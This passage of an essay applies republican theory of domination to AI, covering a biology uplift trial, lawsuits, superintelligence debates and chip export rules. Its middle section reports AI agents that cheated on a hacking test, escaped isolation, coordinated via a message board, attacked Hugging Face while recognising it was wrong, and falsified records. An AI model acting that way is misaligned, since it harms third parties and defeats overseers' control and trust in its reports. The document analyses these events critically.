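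Both versions assume that he already has the ability. The best public evidence on whether AI gives novices this kind of ability is a trial from the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

In the study, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught either group how to do the work.

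Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, as did 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 percent and 12 percent. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, and people with AI found it less useful as the weeks went by.

AI may still have helped. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the steps. Hong and colleagues combined the results and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would make AI a hindrance, to 2.62.

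The trial's organizers provided a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, which made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. Even so, about 19 out of 20 participants failed. So in the summer of 2025, a typical novice with a chatbot didn't have the power to cause a biological catastrophe.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case for later models. The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and some of the failures came from technical errors that better models may avoid. People are also getting more practice with AI, and someone could connect it to equipment that automates laboratory work. Lack of manual skill may remain an obstacle for longer, since a chatbot can't do the physical work. Hong and colleagues tested only novices and suggest that trained biologists benefit more because they can recognize a wrong answer.

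### Danger without a master

According to Horder's *Criminal Law and Republican Liberty* (2021), Pettit thinks the main justification for criminal law's traditional concerns is that the law protects people from domination. If Gädeke is right that many criminals don't dominate anyone, that can't be the whole explanation. The state still has an obvious reason to stop these criminals, which is that people don't want to be robbed or killed. Gädeke adds that a mugger restricts his victim's choices, though she remains a free person, and that punishing him confirms her equal standing.

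But once the argument rests on safety, probability matters, as it doesn't with the kindly slaveholder. People can usually live with a danger that will almost certainly never materialize, unless the harm would be enormous. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $40,000 fraud has an expected cost of $40 a year. The same chance of an attack that would kill a million people has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year, which would justify expensive precautions even if the attacker dominated nobody.

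The precautions may also do a different kind of harm from the one they prevent. Suppose a new agency can refuse anyone access to powerful AI, and the public has little control over the agency. Its defenders could argue that it removes more domination than it creates if the criminals it stops were dominating people. But if those criminals were merely dangerous, the agency creates domination and removes none, so its defenders can't claim that it makes people freer on balance. They have to argue that the extra safety is worth some loss of freedom, which may well be true.

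When criminals do dominate people, it is often because they can count on going unpunished. Governments can address this by putting pressure on countries that shelter extortionists, investigating frauds against poor people as seriously as frauds against banks, and helping clinics secure their computers. None of these measures requires deciding who may have powerful AI. Controlling access is easier to justify for weapons that could kill thousands, because punishment would come too late. But the argument from domination is weak when an attacker wants to kill people rather than rule them, so the case for that control has to rest mainly on safety.

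## Can a misaligned AI system dominate people?

A misaligned AI system is one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. It could harm people without anyone wanting it to, whereas a company that cuts off its customers or a swindler who robs them acts deliberately. Whether a misaligned system could also dominate people depends on what kind of thing it is.

On the standard republican view, only agents can dominate, because to be dominated is to be at the mercy of another's will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, weather and disease dominate us only in a metaphorical sense, since domination is a complaint about how others treat us. Lovett counts something as an agent if it has a general ability to act intentionally on its beliefs and desires.

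Much software fails this test and can still control people's lives. The economist Yanis Varoufakis describes warehouses where algorithms assign work and cut slow workers' hours or even dismiss them. The workers usually cannot appeal. Republicans such as Pettit and Lovett would answer that people dominate others through such systems, and that in this case the warehouse's owner is the workers' master because the owner chose the software and can change it.

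That answer assumes the owner can control the software. In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of hundreds of AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out long tasks with little human direction.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a researcher from another organization to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a detailed account of the attack.

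OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on a test of hacking ability. Each was told to break into a piece of software using one particular flaw and no other method. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be broken into that way, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but some discovered that they could leave messages for other agents. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and within days they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

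About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face concluded that they wanted the answers to the test, but METR found that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring system. The agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined in because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board at the time quickly took part.

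The attack lasted about two and a half days and reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Early on July 12, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

METR's account has some weaknesses. OpenAI set the limits of the investigation and could remove non-public information, although METR says it disclosed any important removals. There were also far too many records for three people to read, so METR had them analyzed by AI agents running on one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR warns that the agents' summaries may have been too charitable to the attackers or made them seem better coordinated than they were.

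### Did the attackers have beliefs and desires?

The agents attacked Hugging Face partly because of a mistake. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the code that each of them needed to pass the test. They could have submitted these codes and received full marks. But they had read a paper about the test and wrongly concluded that OpenAI's scoring system would also check how they had obtained the codes. Hundreds of them then spent days trying to get around this check.

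This behavior is hard to explain without saying that the agents wanted to pass and believed something false. Anyone who knew only how OpenAI really scored the test would have expected them to submit their codes and stop. A storm's path doesn't depend on beliefs in this way. The agents also divided up the work. One issued about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group.

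The agents' actions fit their stated reasons, which weakens the objection that AI models have learned to write like people and so produce human-sounding reasons without wanting anything. Republicans can't easily object that only conscious things can have desires, because they already count companies as agents, and a company has no feelings apart from those of its members. They could add consciousness to the requirements, but Lovett's definition doesn't mention it.

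By that definition, the July agents were, or very nearly were, agents in the philosophical sense too. They also seem to have formed what Lovett and Pettit call a capable team, one ready to act together. Unlike a stranger in the park who suggests an assault to another stranger, an AI agent that used the message board to propose an attack took little risk, and hundreds of others were ready to help.

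### Who had power over whom?

If the attackers were agents, perhaps they dominated Hugging Face. They could read some of its private records for about two days, and Hugging Face couldn't stop them until it had noticed them and traced what they were using. Nobody controlled their power, but it was as brief as a mugger's, and philosophers who deny that muggers dominate their victims would deny it here too. A slaveholder keeps his power even when the slave knows about it, whereas these agents lost theirs once Hugging Face had found them and shut them out. OpenAI later deactivated the model that most of them ran on.

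OpenAI seems not to have dominated Hugging Face through the agents as a warehouse owner dominates workers through an algorithm, because a master can decide whether to use his power. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, so it couldn't have called the agents off any earlier. The agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. Others might still hold that OpenAI dominated Hugging Face, and California's lawsuit over the incident refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face".

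A third answer is that nobody dominated anybody, and the agents were a hazard like a gas leak. This fits with OpenAI not intending the attack, and it still leaves the company responsible, just as a gas supplier is responsible for its pipes. But the agents, unlike gas, falsified some of their own records. METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of those it examined. METR thinks the agents were experimenting with ways to fool the automated scoring system, not people. Even so, anyone guarding against such agents has to consider their knowledge and goals, as with a human opponent.

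The first answer best describes the attack itself, provided such a brief power can count as domination. But OpenAI's power to decide whether to run such tests was more lasting. Suppose your neighbor keeps a bear behind a fence he knows is weak. He can't tell the bear whom to bite, so he doesn't rule you through the bear. But he alone decides whether you can safely use your garden. The weak fence makes using your garden a worse option, which Pettit counts as interference. Similarly, OpenAI chose to run thousands of agents with hacking skills and without some of the usual safeguards, and Hugging Face had no say.

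The comparison depends on what OpenAI knew, because accidents don't count as interference. METR reports that on June 26, agents gained full control of an internal system that OpenAI used to supply them with software. On July 4, agents' heavy use of that system caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused some tests, dealt with the weakness, replaced the system with a fresh copy and approved a restart on July 7. So OpenAI knew that its agents could get past their restrictions. It is harder to show that OpenAI expected them to attack another company.

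### A lawsuit four months later

On November 16, California sued OpenAI. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the AI did not simply go "rogue". It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. A court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

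OpenAI says that California's lawsuit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The lawsuit is an example of responsive control. It can't undo the break-in or deter the agents that carried it out, because a fine has no effect on a program that stops running when its test ends. It can work only by putting pressure on OpenAI, which cares about money and its reputation.

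The fines alone might not be much of a deterrent. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the fines would total $400,000, about the value of the computing credits that METR used in its six-day investigation. A court could also count violations in a way that produces a much larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

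A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter more, because it could prevent the next incident. The lawsuit could therefore provide some preventive control for people who might be harmed later. Hugging Face and its customers had no such protection in July.

Responsive control also requires someone to find out what happened. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80 or more incidents. The state announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month. It complains that OpenAI sent little beyond public information and redacted messages. A coalition of 15 states has also demanded transparency from the company, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

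METR got much better access than the state says it did, but only because OpenAI invited it in. METR praises the company's openness. It also admits that its worry about discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators affected some of its decisions in drafting the report, though it stands by its conclusions. This is a mild form of the deference that republicans expect from people who depend on someone else's permission.

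### A kind master that nobody can switch off

A lawsuit is useful only if there is still a working court and a developer able to obey its rulings, and a much more capable AI system might leave neither. Most people who worry about this hope to make such a system friendly. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that friendliness would not be enough.

He starts from a remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who said in 1970 that if we were lucky, computers might keep us as pets. Sparrow replies that a kind owner's pets are still pets. He is thinking of a superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than people in almost every way. His argument can be put in five steps:

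1. We should want to be free.
2. If we should want to be free, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. Anything that can interfere in our choices at will, without our control, dominates us.
4. Even a friendly superintelligence could interfere in our choices at will.
5. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Step 4 needs the most defense. Sparrow argues that a government is compatible with freedom only if citizens can stop it when it fails to convince them, in the last resort by overthrowing it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so he concludes that people would not be free under even a friendly one that asked them what they wanted and then carried it out, as civil servants are supposed to do. He takes the premise that nobody could overthrow it from the people who worry about superintelligence, who want it to be friendly because they expect it to escape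 any outside control.

Developers might instead build the system so that it could never want to harm people. Sparrow distinguishes a system that never *will* turn on us from one that never *could*, and accepts that the second might leave us free. But he doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, or that a system with built-in limits on its wants would still be an agent. And if its idea of our interests were fixed, that idea might come to differ from ours.

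Pettit's theory leaves a little room for this solution. He normally requires an external check, but he allows that an internal obstacle can reduce domination if it disables the powerful person as a deep-seated neurosis does. A built-in limit that made harm impossible might meet this standard, but a trained tendency to behave well would not, because a system can still act against it. The July agents, for example, recognized that their attack was wrong and carried it out anyway.

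Sparrow concludes that if AI research might produce a superintelligence, we should reconsider whether to do it at all. He doesn't claim to know how likely that is. His argument concerns a system powerful enough to rule everyone, not the slower danger that citizens lose influence over their institutions.

### Should we want God not to exist?

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument proves too much. A God who knows everything, can do anything and is perfectly good could interfere in our choices whenever he liked, and we couldn't stop him, overthrow him or look him in the eye as equals. If these are good reasons not to want a friendly superintelligence, they are equally good reasons not to want God to exist. Many people do want God to exist, including some who don't believe that he does, so they have to reject one of the steps in Sparrow's argument.

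Luck finds no relevant difference between God and a friendly superintelligence. The doubt about built-in limits applies to both, since a perfectly good God can't want to do evil, but people still think of God as an agent. Luck therefore accepts that the superintelligence would dominate us and rejects step 1, arguing that we should want to be free, but not so free that nothing could dominate us for the right reasons.

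In Luck's main example, humanity uses a superintelligence to live in luxury, becomes corrupt, and decides to attack every alien civilization that might threaten its comfort. In one version, the machine can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the machine stops the attack. The second version is better, even though the machine dominates people only in that version. Luck adds that parents have some uncontrolled power over their children, and that removing all of it would make proper care impossible.

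The alien example shows that preventing an atrocity can matter more than freedom, but not that losing freedom is harmless. Republicans could want the attack stopped and still prefer that people had some control over whatever stopped it. The comparison with parents is weaker, because children grow up and a court can remove them from a cruel home, while people under a superintelligence could not expect to outgrow its control or have a court free them from it.

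Luck's argument also leaves out that a superintelligence, unlike God, would exist only if people chose to build it. If Sparrow is right about its power, those people would be choosing a master for everyone else. God is good by definition in Luck's example, but the builders would have to find out whether their machine was good, and might be wrong. Luck accepts part of this, and isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate us.

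### One project or many?

People who want to centralize AI and people who want to spread it both cite the danger of misaligned systems, but the arithmetic doesn't support either side as clearly as they may think.

Suppose each developer has a 2 percent chance per year of a serious loss of control, independently of the others. With one developer, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 2 percent. With ten, it is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 percent. Having fewer developers therefore lowers the chance of a failure, but not necessarily the expected damage. If a single project did the work of all ten, its system might run in ten times as many places, and a failure could do ten times as much damage. The expected damage would then be the same in both cases, but the single project's failure might be too large to recover from.

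The number of developers may also affect how likely each is to fail. Developers with rivals may hurry, and California alleges that OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety. A project without rivals could spend longer testing. It could also withdraw a dangerous model, as OpenAI did after the attack, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights.

However, an outside company, Hugging Face, discovered the July attack. It had its own staff and its own reasons to investigate, and OpenAI says it knew nothing about the attack until Hugging Face got in touch. If one organization had run both companies' systems, there might have been nobody else to notice. About 95 percent of the attackers were copies of a single model, which helps explain why so many behaved alike. If the same model ran a country's banks and hospitals and also watched for intruders, one flaw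 could affect all of these systems at once. METR faced a small version of this problem when it had to rely on one of the models it was investigating.

Having many developers protects people from a shared flaw only if their systems are different enough. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies. Anthropic's agents have also escaped from closed test environments to cheat on tasks. If ten developers train their models in similar ways, the same failure may just have ten chances to occur. But this record is also a problem for centralizers, since the major companies are the most likely to run a single project or receive the few licenses.

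METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones or review the findings. This would be useful with any number of developers, but it would be needed more if there were only one. Outsiders can now compare several companies' accounts and ask why one reports fewer failures than another. With a single project, they would have only that project's account, unless the law gave them a right to inspect its records.

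## When does public control of AI become the greater domination?

A government that ran the only AI project, or decided who could run one, would also have police, courts and an army. People who are unhappy with a company can often switch to another, but few can easily leave their country. Such a government could therefore dominate more people, in more of their choices, than a company could.

Whether a state that controls AI would dominate its people depends on how well they control its power. AI can weaken the four things republican theorists mainly rely on for that control: divided authority, officials who have to give public reasons, real chances to contest decisions, and a state that can't function without its citizens' cooperation.

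### How citizens keep a state in check

Pettit (2024), in *Dispersing Power within the State*, defends what he calls a polycentric state, in which several bodies share power and can block or correct one another. The Greek historian Polybius admired the Roman republic for this division of power in the second century BCE. Only a magistrate could propose a law in Rome, and only an assembly of citizens could pass it. A citizen with a complaint against an official could appeal to one of ten tribunes, who acted much like modern ombudsmen.

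Pettit sorts the means of popular control into three kinds. Disciplinary controls make officials follow the law and give reasons for what they do. Contestatory controls let people challenge officials in the courts, the media or the streets, or ask an independent authority to step in. Selectional controls let people choose officials, either by voting or through open appointment procedures that they can challenge.

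An agency that licensed powerful AI models would need to publish its criteria and explain each refusal. Applicants would need a right to appeal to a judge whom the agency could neither appoint nor dismiss, and an elected legislature would need the power to replace the agency's head.

Most of the time, nobody needs to use these powers. Officials who know that a court may overturn a decision make it more carefully. Pettit calls this standby control and considers it even more important than active control. But it works only while officials believe that people would notice an abuse and could do something about it.

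Critics have long objected that divided power makes government impossible. Thomas Hobbes compared a divided state to a man with another man growing out of his side. Pettit replies that the final authority can be the state as a whole, just as Oxford University is made up of its colleges and isn't one of them. Populists object that nobody elected the judges and central bankers who obstruct an elected leader. Pettit thinks that elections are only one way for people to control a government, and that relying on them alone would let a majority tyrannize everyone else.

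The most important objection for AI is that divided governments are slow. Pettit concedes that the United States suffers from gridlock and blames its unusually radical division of power, since the president and both houses of Congress are elected separately and can obstruct one another. In Australia, legislators choose the prime minister and must keep supporting the government or risk its fall, while the courts, the electoral commission and the auditors remain independent. Pettit tentatively suggests that this system explains why Australia has less gridlock, but a comparison of two countries can't establish that.

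Still, the Australian model suggests how a government could act quickly on AI without becoming a master. One agency might have the power to halt a dangerous model within hours, as long as a court could promptly review the order and the legislature could change the agency's powers. The company and its customers would lose some preventive control over the agency but keep abortive and responsive control.

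### A state that no longer needs its citizens

Somebody has to enforce constitutional rules against a government that ignores them. Pettit ultimately relies on the people's readiness to resist, although Simpson and Guillery doubt that this can make any individual secure. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains why governments have had to take such resistance seriously and why AI may change that.

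Governments have always needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. To compete with other states, they needed educated workers and willing soldiers, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs security forces staffed by people, who may refuse an order or let a crowd through.

AI could let a government do without the taxes, office work and military service its people now provide. Suppose taxes on wages supply 60 percent of a government's revenue, and half of all workers strike for a month. The government loses about 30 percent of that month's revenue. If AI companies come to pay nearly all the tax and wages supply only 5 percent, the same strike costs it about 2.5 percent. AI administrators could also keep government offices open during the strike, and autonomous weapons could replace soldiers who might have sided with the strikers.

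Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and depend less on everyone else. The comparison supports their argument only up to a point. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one, so a government that can ignore its citizens doesn't always do so.

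The change could happen without a coup or any plan to oppress people. A country that kept human soldiers and officials might fall behind rivals that replaced theirs with AI. Each replacement might also seem an improvement, because citizens would get faster services, less petty corruption and less crime. But the surveillance that prevents crime could also let a government predict a protest and stop it before it began. Citizens would then be well served but have no more say than the slaves of a kindly master. They would have lost their standby control, even if the law still gave them the right to protest.

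A basic income, the obvious remedy for mass unemployment, could make public domination worse. Republican theorists favor a basic income partly because it lets people refuse a bad employer. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that when a government becomes most people's main source of income, it gains economic power over them. An official who can suspend someone's payments for attending a demonstration has much the same hold over that person as an employer who can fire staff at will. A basic income therefore protects people only if the law entitles them to it and independent courts can make the government pay.

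A state can depend on its citizens without being accountable to them. Slaveholders depended on their slaves' work and still dominated them. A state's dependence gives citizens some control only if they can withhold their cooperation and enough of them do so together.

Many pensioners and severely disabled people neither work nor fight, and may receive more from the government than they pay in tax, yet democracies still let them vote. This suggests that law and habit restrain governments to some extent. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these people have working relatives and neighbors who would object if they lost their rights. They also note that nobody has seen a society that didn't depend on human labor, so nobody knows how well elections and courts would work in one. Their argument gives a good reason to expect one important restraint on governments to weaken, but it can't establish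 whether the others would fail too.

### Between a despotic state and an absent one

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, argue that keeping powerful AI away from governments altogether is also dangerous. They draw on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who hold that liberty survives only in a narrow corridor between a "despotic Leviathan", a state strong enough to crush society, and an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights. (Leviathan was Hobbes's name for the state.) A country stays in the corridor when state and society are both strong and each keeps pace with the other.

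Bullock and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that do at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental work. AGI could give a government enough surveillance and control to become despotic. If it spread faster among private groups than within government, those groups might become too powerful for the government to restrain. Republican theorists would call the first danger imperium and the second dominium.

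In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, Songhori (2026) had four AI models score the power of the state and of society throughout the histories of twelve countries. Britain stayed in the corridor throughout. The revolutions in China in 1949 and Iran in 1979 both led to a dominant state, because the new rulers demobilized the people who had brought them to power. The scores are weak evidence, since the models had probably learned from the same histories and expert ratings that one would use to check the scores. The scored changes in state power from decade to decade were also almost unrelated to the expert index that Songhori used, although that index measures only control of territory.

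Bullock and colleagues expect AGI to change government in three ways, starting with the decisions officials make. Better software could make some of these decisions fairer. The US tax agency audits many low-income people who claim a particular tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for its crude software to check. These audits fall especially hard on Black single mothers. A more capable system could take people's circumstances into account and examine the complicated returns of the rich.

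But cheap monitoring could also let a government punish every minor offense. In 2022, Tesla had to recall driving software that rolled through stop signs at empty intersections. The software had learned this from human drivers, who often do it and rarely get a ticket. Many laws are tolerable only because officials enforce them with discretion. If AI caught every violation, police officers would have less chance to pick on individuals, but whoever decided what the system should look for would have much more power over everybody.

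AI could also make it harder to get a reason that anyone can check. A person who loses a benefit might receive a fluent explanation from the system that made the decision. Bullock and colleagues note that researchers are still studying how faithfully a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. If the explanation is plausible but inaccurate, an appeal court would be reviewing reasons that were not the basis for the decision.

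The second change would be in how governments organize their work. An ordinary ministry has thousands of employees who may object to an order, delay it or tell a journalist. A single AI system could run as many copies as the work required, all taking instructions from the same few people. Bullock and colleagues warn that unless governments deliberately spread control over such systems, very few people will make the decisions, and a free society can't survive that.

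Formally independent institutions wouldn't be enough to prevent public domination if they and the government all relied on one AI model. A country could keep a separate court, auditor and electoral commission, as Pettit recommends, but anyone who could secretly alter the model would influence both the government and the bodies meant to restrain it. To divide power in practice, these bodies would need different systems, or enough skilled people to work without AI.

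Finally, AGI could change how citizens tell a government what they want. Researchers have experimented with "digital twins", AI models of individual citizens that predict their views on policy and might one day vote for them. Few people have time to study a thousand proposals a year, so a good twin could give them more influence than they have now. But even a twin that was right 99 percent of the time would misrepresent its owner on about ten of those proposals. The greater danger is that a government that managed the twins could control which views they reported, and people who had left politics to their twins might be slow to notice.

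A government could be despotic and fail to keep order at the same time. The image of a corridor can obscure this, because it suggests that a country moving away from one danger must be moving toward the other. Bullock and colleagues describe a possible arms race in which AI helps governments watch people while also helping people hide their money, messages and identities. Organized criminals would probably put more effort into hiding than ordinary citizens would. The government might then know almost everything about law-abiding people and still be unable to protect them from gangs, and giving it more power over everyone wouldn't necessarily help.

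### Powers that restrain one another

In *Bounding Power*, first published in 2006, the political scientist Daniel Deudney (2010) makes a similar argument about international security. He holds that people are secure only if they avoid both anarchy, where no authority restrains violence, and hierarchy, where some people rule over others. As weapons become more destructive and reach further, people have to solve this problem over a larger area. Deudney thinks nuclear weapons have extended it to the whole world.

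His alternative is "negarchy", which Inoguchi (2008), in a review of *Bounding Power*, explains as an order that arises mainly from mutual restraints. Unlike the gunmen in Schmidt's Wild West, each power in a negarchy can hold the others back. Montesquieu admired eighteenth-century Britain because the king and both houses of Parliament had to act together to make a law.

A similar arrangement for AI might require several independent bodies to agree before anyone could train or use a system above a certain strength. For example, a national agency, a court and a team of foreign inspectors might each have the power to keep a data center switched off. None of them could use the system alone, so none would have to rely on the others' goodwill. The arrangement would fail if they conspired, or if someone built a second data center in secret.

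Inoguchi mainly questions how the world could get there. Countries with nuclear weapons won't easily give them up, and forcing them to could cause the violence and hierarchy that Deudney wants to avoid. Companies and governments with a lead in AI would likewise have to accept restraints that would set them back more than anyone else. They may be more willing while several are close rivals, since each has something to fear from the others. A company or government that was far ahead would have little reason to agree.

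### If attack is cheap

Some people doubt that any system of shared restraint could work against AI weapons and conclude that only one or two governments should hold the most powerful AI. They argue that AI could make some weapons much cheaper to use than to stop. A country can spend hundreds of billions of dollars on missile defense and still be vulnerable to a bomb in a shipping container. Someone who could design one disease could release two at once, while doctors would have to prepare for every disease an attacker might choose. If enough people had such weapons, someone would probably use one eventually.

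Delay would make the weapons harder to control. According to Bullock and colleagues, the computing power needed to bring a language model up to a given standard has halved about every eight months since 2012. If that continued and hardware prices stayed the same, the cost of training a model would fall from $1 billion to about $1 million in less than seven years. A government that waited until then to stop dangerous models would have to watch thousands of businesses. On this argument, the American and Chinese governments would intrude less by taking over the leading projects now and denying dangerous abilities to everyone else. They could still let people use safer AI for medicine, science and business.

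If a government had a monopoly on powerful AI, everyone would be at the mercy of the few officials who controlled it. Defenders of such a monopoly answer that the officials would need to be only slightly benevolent for everyone else to be provided for. If AI made the world economy 100 times as large and the officials gave other people just 1 percent of it, that share would equal everything the world produces today.

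This is the problem of the kindly slaveholder on a much larger scale. People could do nothing if their rulers changed their minds, or died and left the power to someone worse.

Even someone who cares only about the probability of harm should hesitate. If the rulers had a 1 percent chance of turning cruel each year, independent of other years, the chance that they would do so at least once in 50 years would be about 40 percent. A monopoly that nobody could end would carry this risk indefinitely.

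Enforcing the monopoly would also become more intrusive over time. If the cost of training kept falling at the same rate, the $1 billion model would cost about $1,000 after a little over 13 years, and the monopolists would have to worry about what people did on home computers. The trend may stop long before then. The two governments could build limits into every chip and model people were allowed to use, but this would give them even more power over everyone else.

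The monopoly's defenders can reasonably reply that people killed by a new disease have no freedom to protect. And if attacks are as easy as they fear, people may also end up with a master without the monopoly, since anyone with such a weapon could make demands. Republicans would then have to choose between a master who certainly exists and others who might appear. They could reasonably choose the monopoly if the danger was great enough and nothing milder would work.

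Defenders can also point out that a single public project could hold the only dangerous models while a legislature, courts and outside inspectors controlled what it did with them. This is their best answer, but it requires them to give up the claim that goodwill is enough. The project would need all the protections that Pettit recommends, at a time when AI could be weakening them.

A monopoly shared by two rival governments would be better in one way, since each could restrain the other. But China would have little reason to stop an American government from mistreating Americans, the United States would have little reason to stop the Chinese government from mistreating its own citizens, and both would have an interest in keeping everyone else weak.

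The argument also supports a narrower monopoly than its defenders want. New diseases are probably harder to defend against than attacks on software, so a government could have good grounds to restrict models that are very good at designing diseases, but weaker grounds to restrict every powerful model.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, makes the opposite case in *All Watched Over* (2026). He accepts that the risks are real and that larger systems will be more intelligent, but argues that nobody should have a monopoly on intelligence, whether a government, a careful company or a well-behaved AI system. Amodei once raised the possibility, while admitting deep uncertainty, that AI systems might one day decide how to distribute resources among people. Barak objects that this looks a lot like a benevolent dictatorship. He attributes America's success to its checks and balances,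 since its presidents haven't all been saints or geniuses.

Barak also warns that governments have often used threats, even real ones, to justify taking away people's freedom. There were Soviet spies in the United States when Senator Joseph McCarthy was hunting for communists. The National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden revealed how much it was spying on everyone else. Barak thinks Americans later saw that the loss of freedom hadn't been worth it.

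They could reach that judgment, and act on it, because they still had a free press, courts and elections. People under a permanent monopoly might not have that opportunity, which makes the precedents more worrying. However, neither spies nor terrorists threatened to kill most of the population. If a weapon could do that, a society with too few safeguards might not survive to correct the mistake. Barak's examples are a reason to demand evidence before giving a government new powers, but they can't show that the evidence will never be good enough.

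Barak doubts that a society can centralize power now and spread it out later, and compares this plan to bloody revolutions that end in authoritarian rule. He wants developers to build the distribution of power into AI from the start. His essay doesn't explain how to do this when only a few organizations can afford the best systems.

### Which public?

Even a government that its own citizens control well can dominate foreigners. In November 2026, for example, the United States adopted a rule about who may use its most advanced computer chips, wherever they are.

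Chinese companies that couldn't import these chips had been renting time on them in other countries' data centers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule will stop companies from using these rentals to get around existing restrictions. It adds that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

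Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires suppliers anywhere to get an American license to provide advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to sell more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule can also apply when a data center starts to serve such customers with chips it already has. Data centers that were already serving them have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

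The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because American officials think buyers there may pass them on. Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier reports the transaction. So a Brazilian company that wants to build a data center in Brazil may have to wait for the American government's permission, while a qualifying American competitor can build one there without a license.

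A country doesn't dominate foreigners merely by declining to sell them something. But once a foreign operator has bought chips, hired staff and signed up customers, the US government can take away some of those customers by threatening to withhold the next generation of chips. Pettit counts a credible threat of this kind as interference.

Brazilians and Malaysians have little control over this power. The rule took effect on November 19, the day it was published, and the government will accept comments until January 19, 2027. Foreign companies can comment or lobby through trade associations, but they can't vote out the officials who will read the comments.

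The rules have also been hard to rely on. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the system, but it formally repealed most of it only in November 2026. A data center in Malaysia therefore lacked even the reliable rules that Lovett's procedural account requires.

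The US government has a serious reason for the rule. If the rule keeps powerful AI from an army that would use it against other countries, it protects some foreigners too. But the foreigners it protects have no more control over the decision than those it harms.

Republican political theorists disagree about who can object to foreign domination. *The Domination of States* (Gädeke 2016) discusses Pettit's view that a state should neither be dominated from abroad nor dominate its own citizens. Pettit thinks every people has a claim against foreign domination, but only states that properly represent their people can make that claim for themselves. He fears that protecting an oppressive government from outside control could amount to licensing murder.

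Gädeke answers that even people under an oppressive government retain a collective power to remake their state, so a foreign power that dominates the state also dominates them in that respect. She also argues that other countries can't justify such domination by promising to free individuals from their own rulers, because domination is a lasting relationship and can't be judged like a single act that does some good.

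On either view, Brazil's elected government has a claim not to be subject to Washington's discretion. The disagreement matters more for people whose own rulers oppress them. A country with a decisive lead in AI could say it was using its power for their benefit, but they would have no way to hold it to that promise and might exchange one master for another. On Gädeke's view, other countries may still oppose oppression, but not take control of the oppressed people's future.

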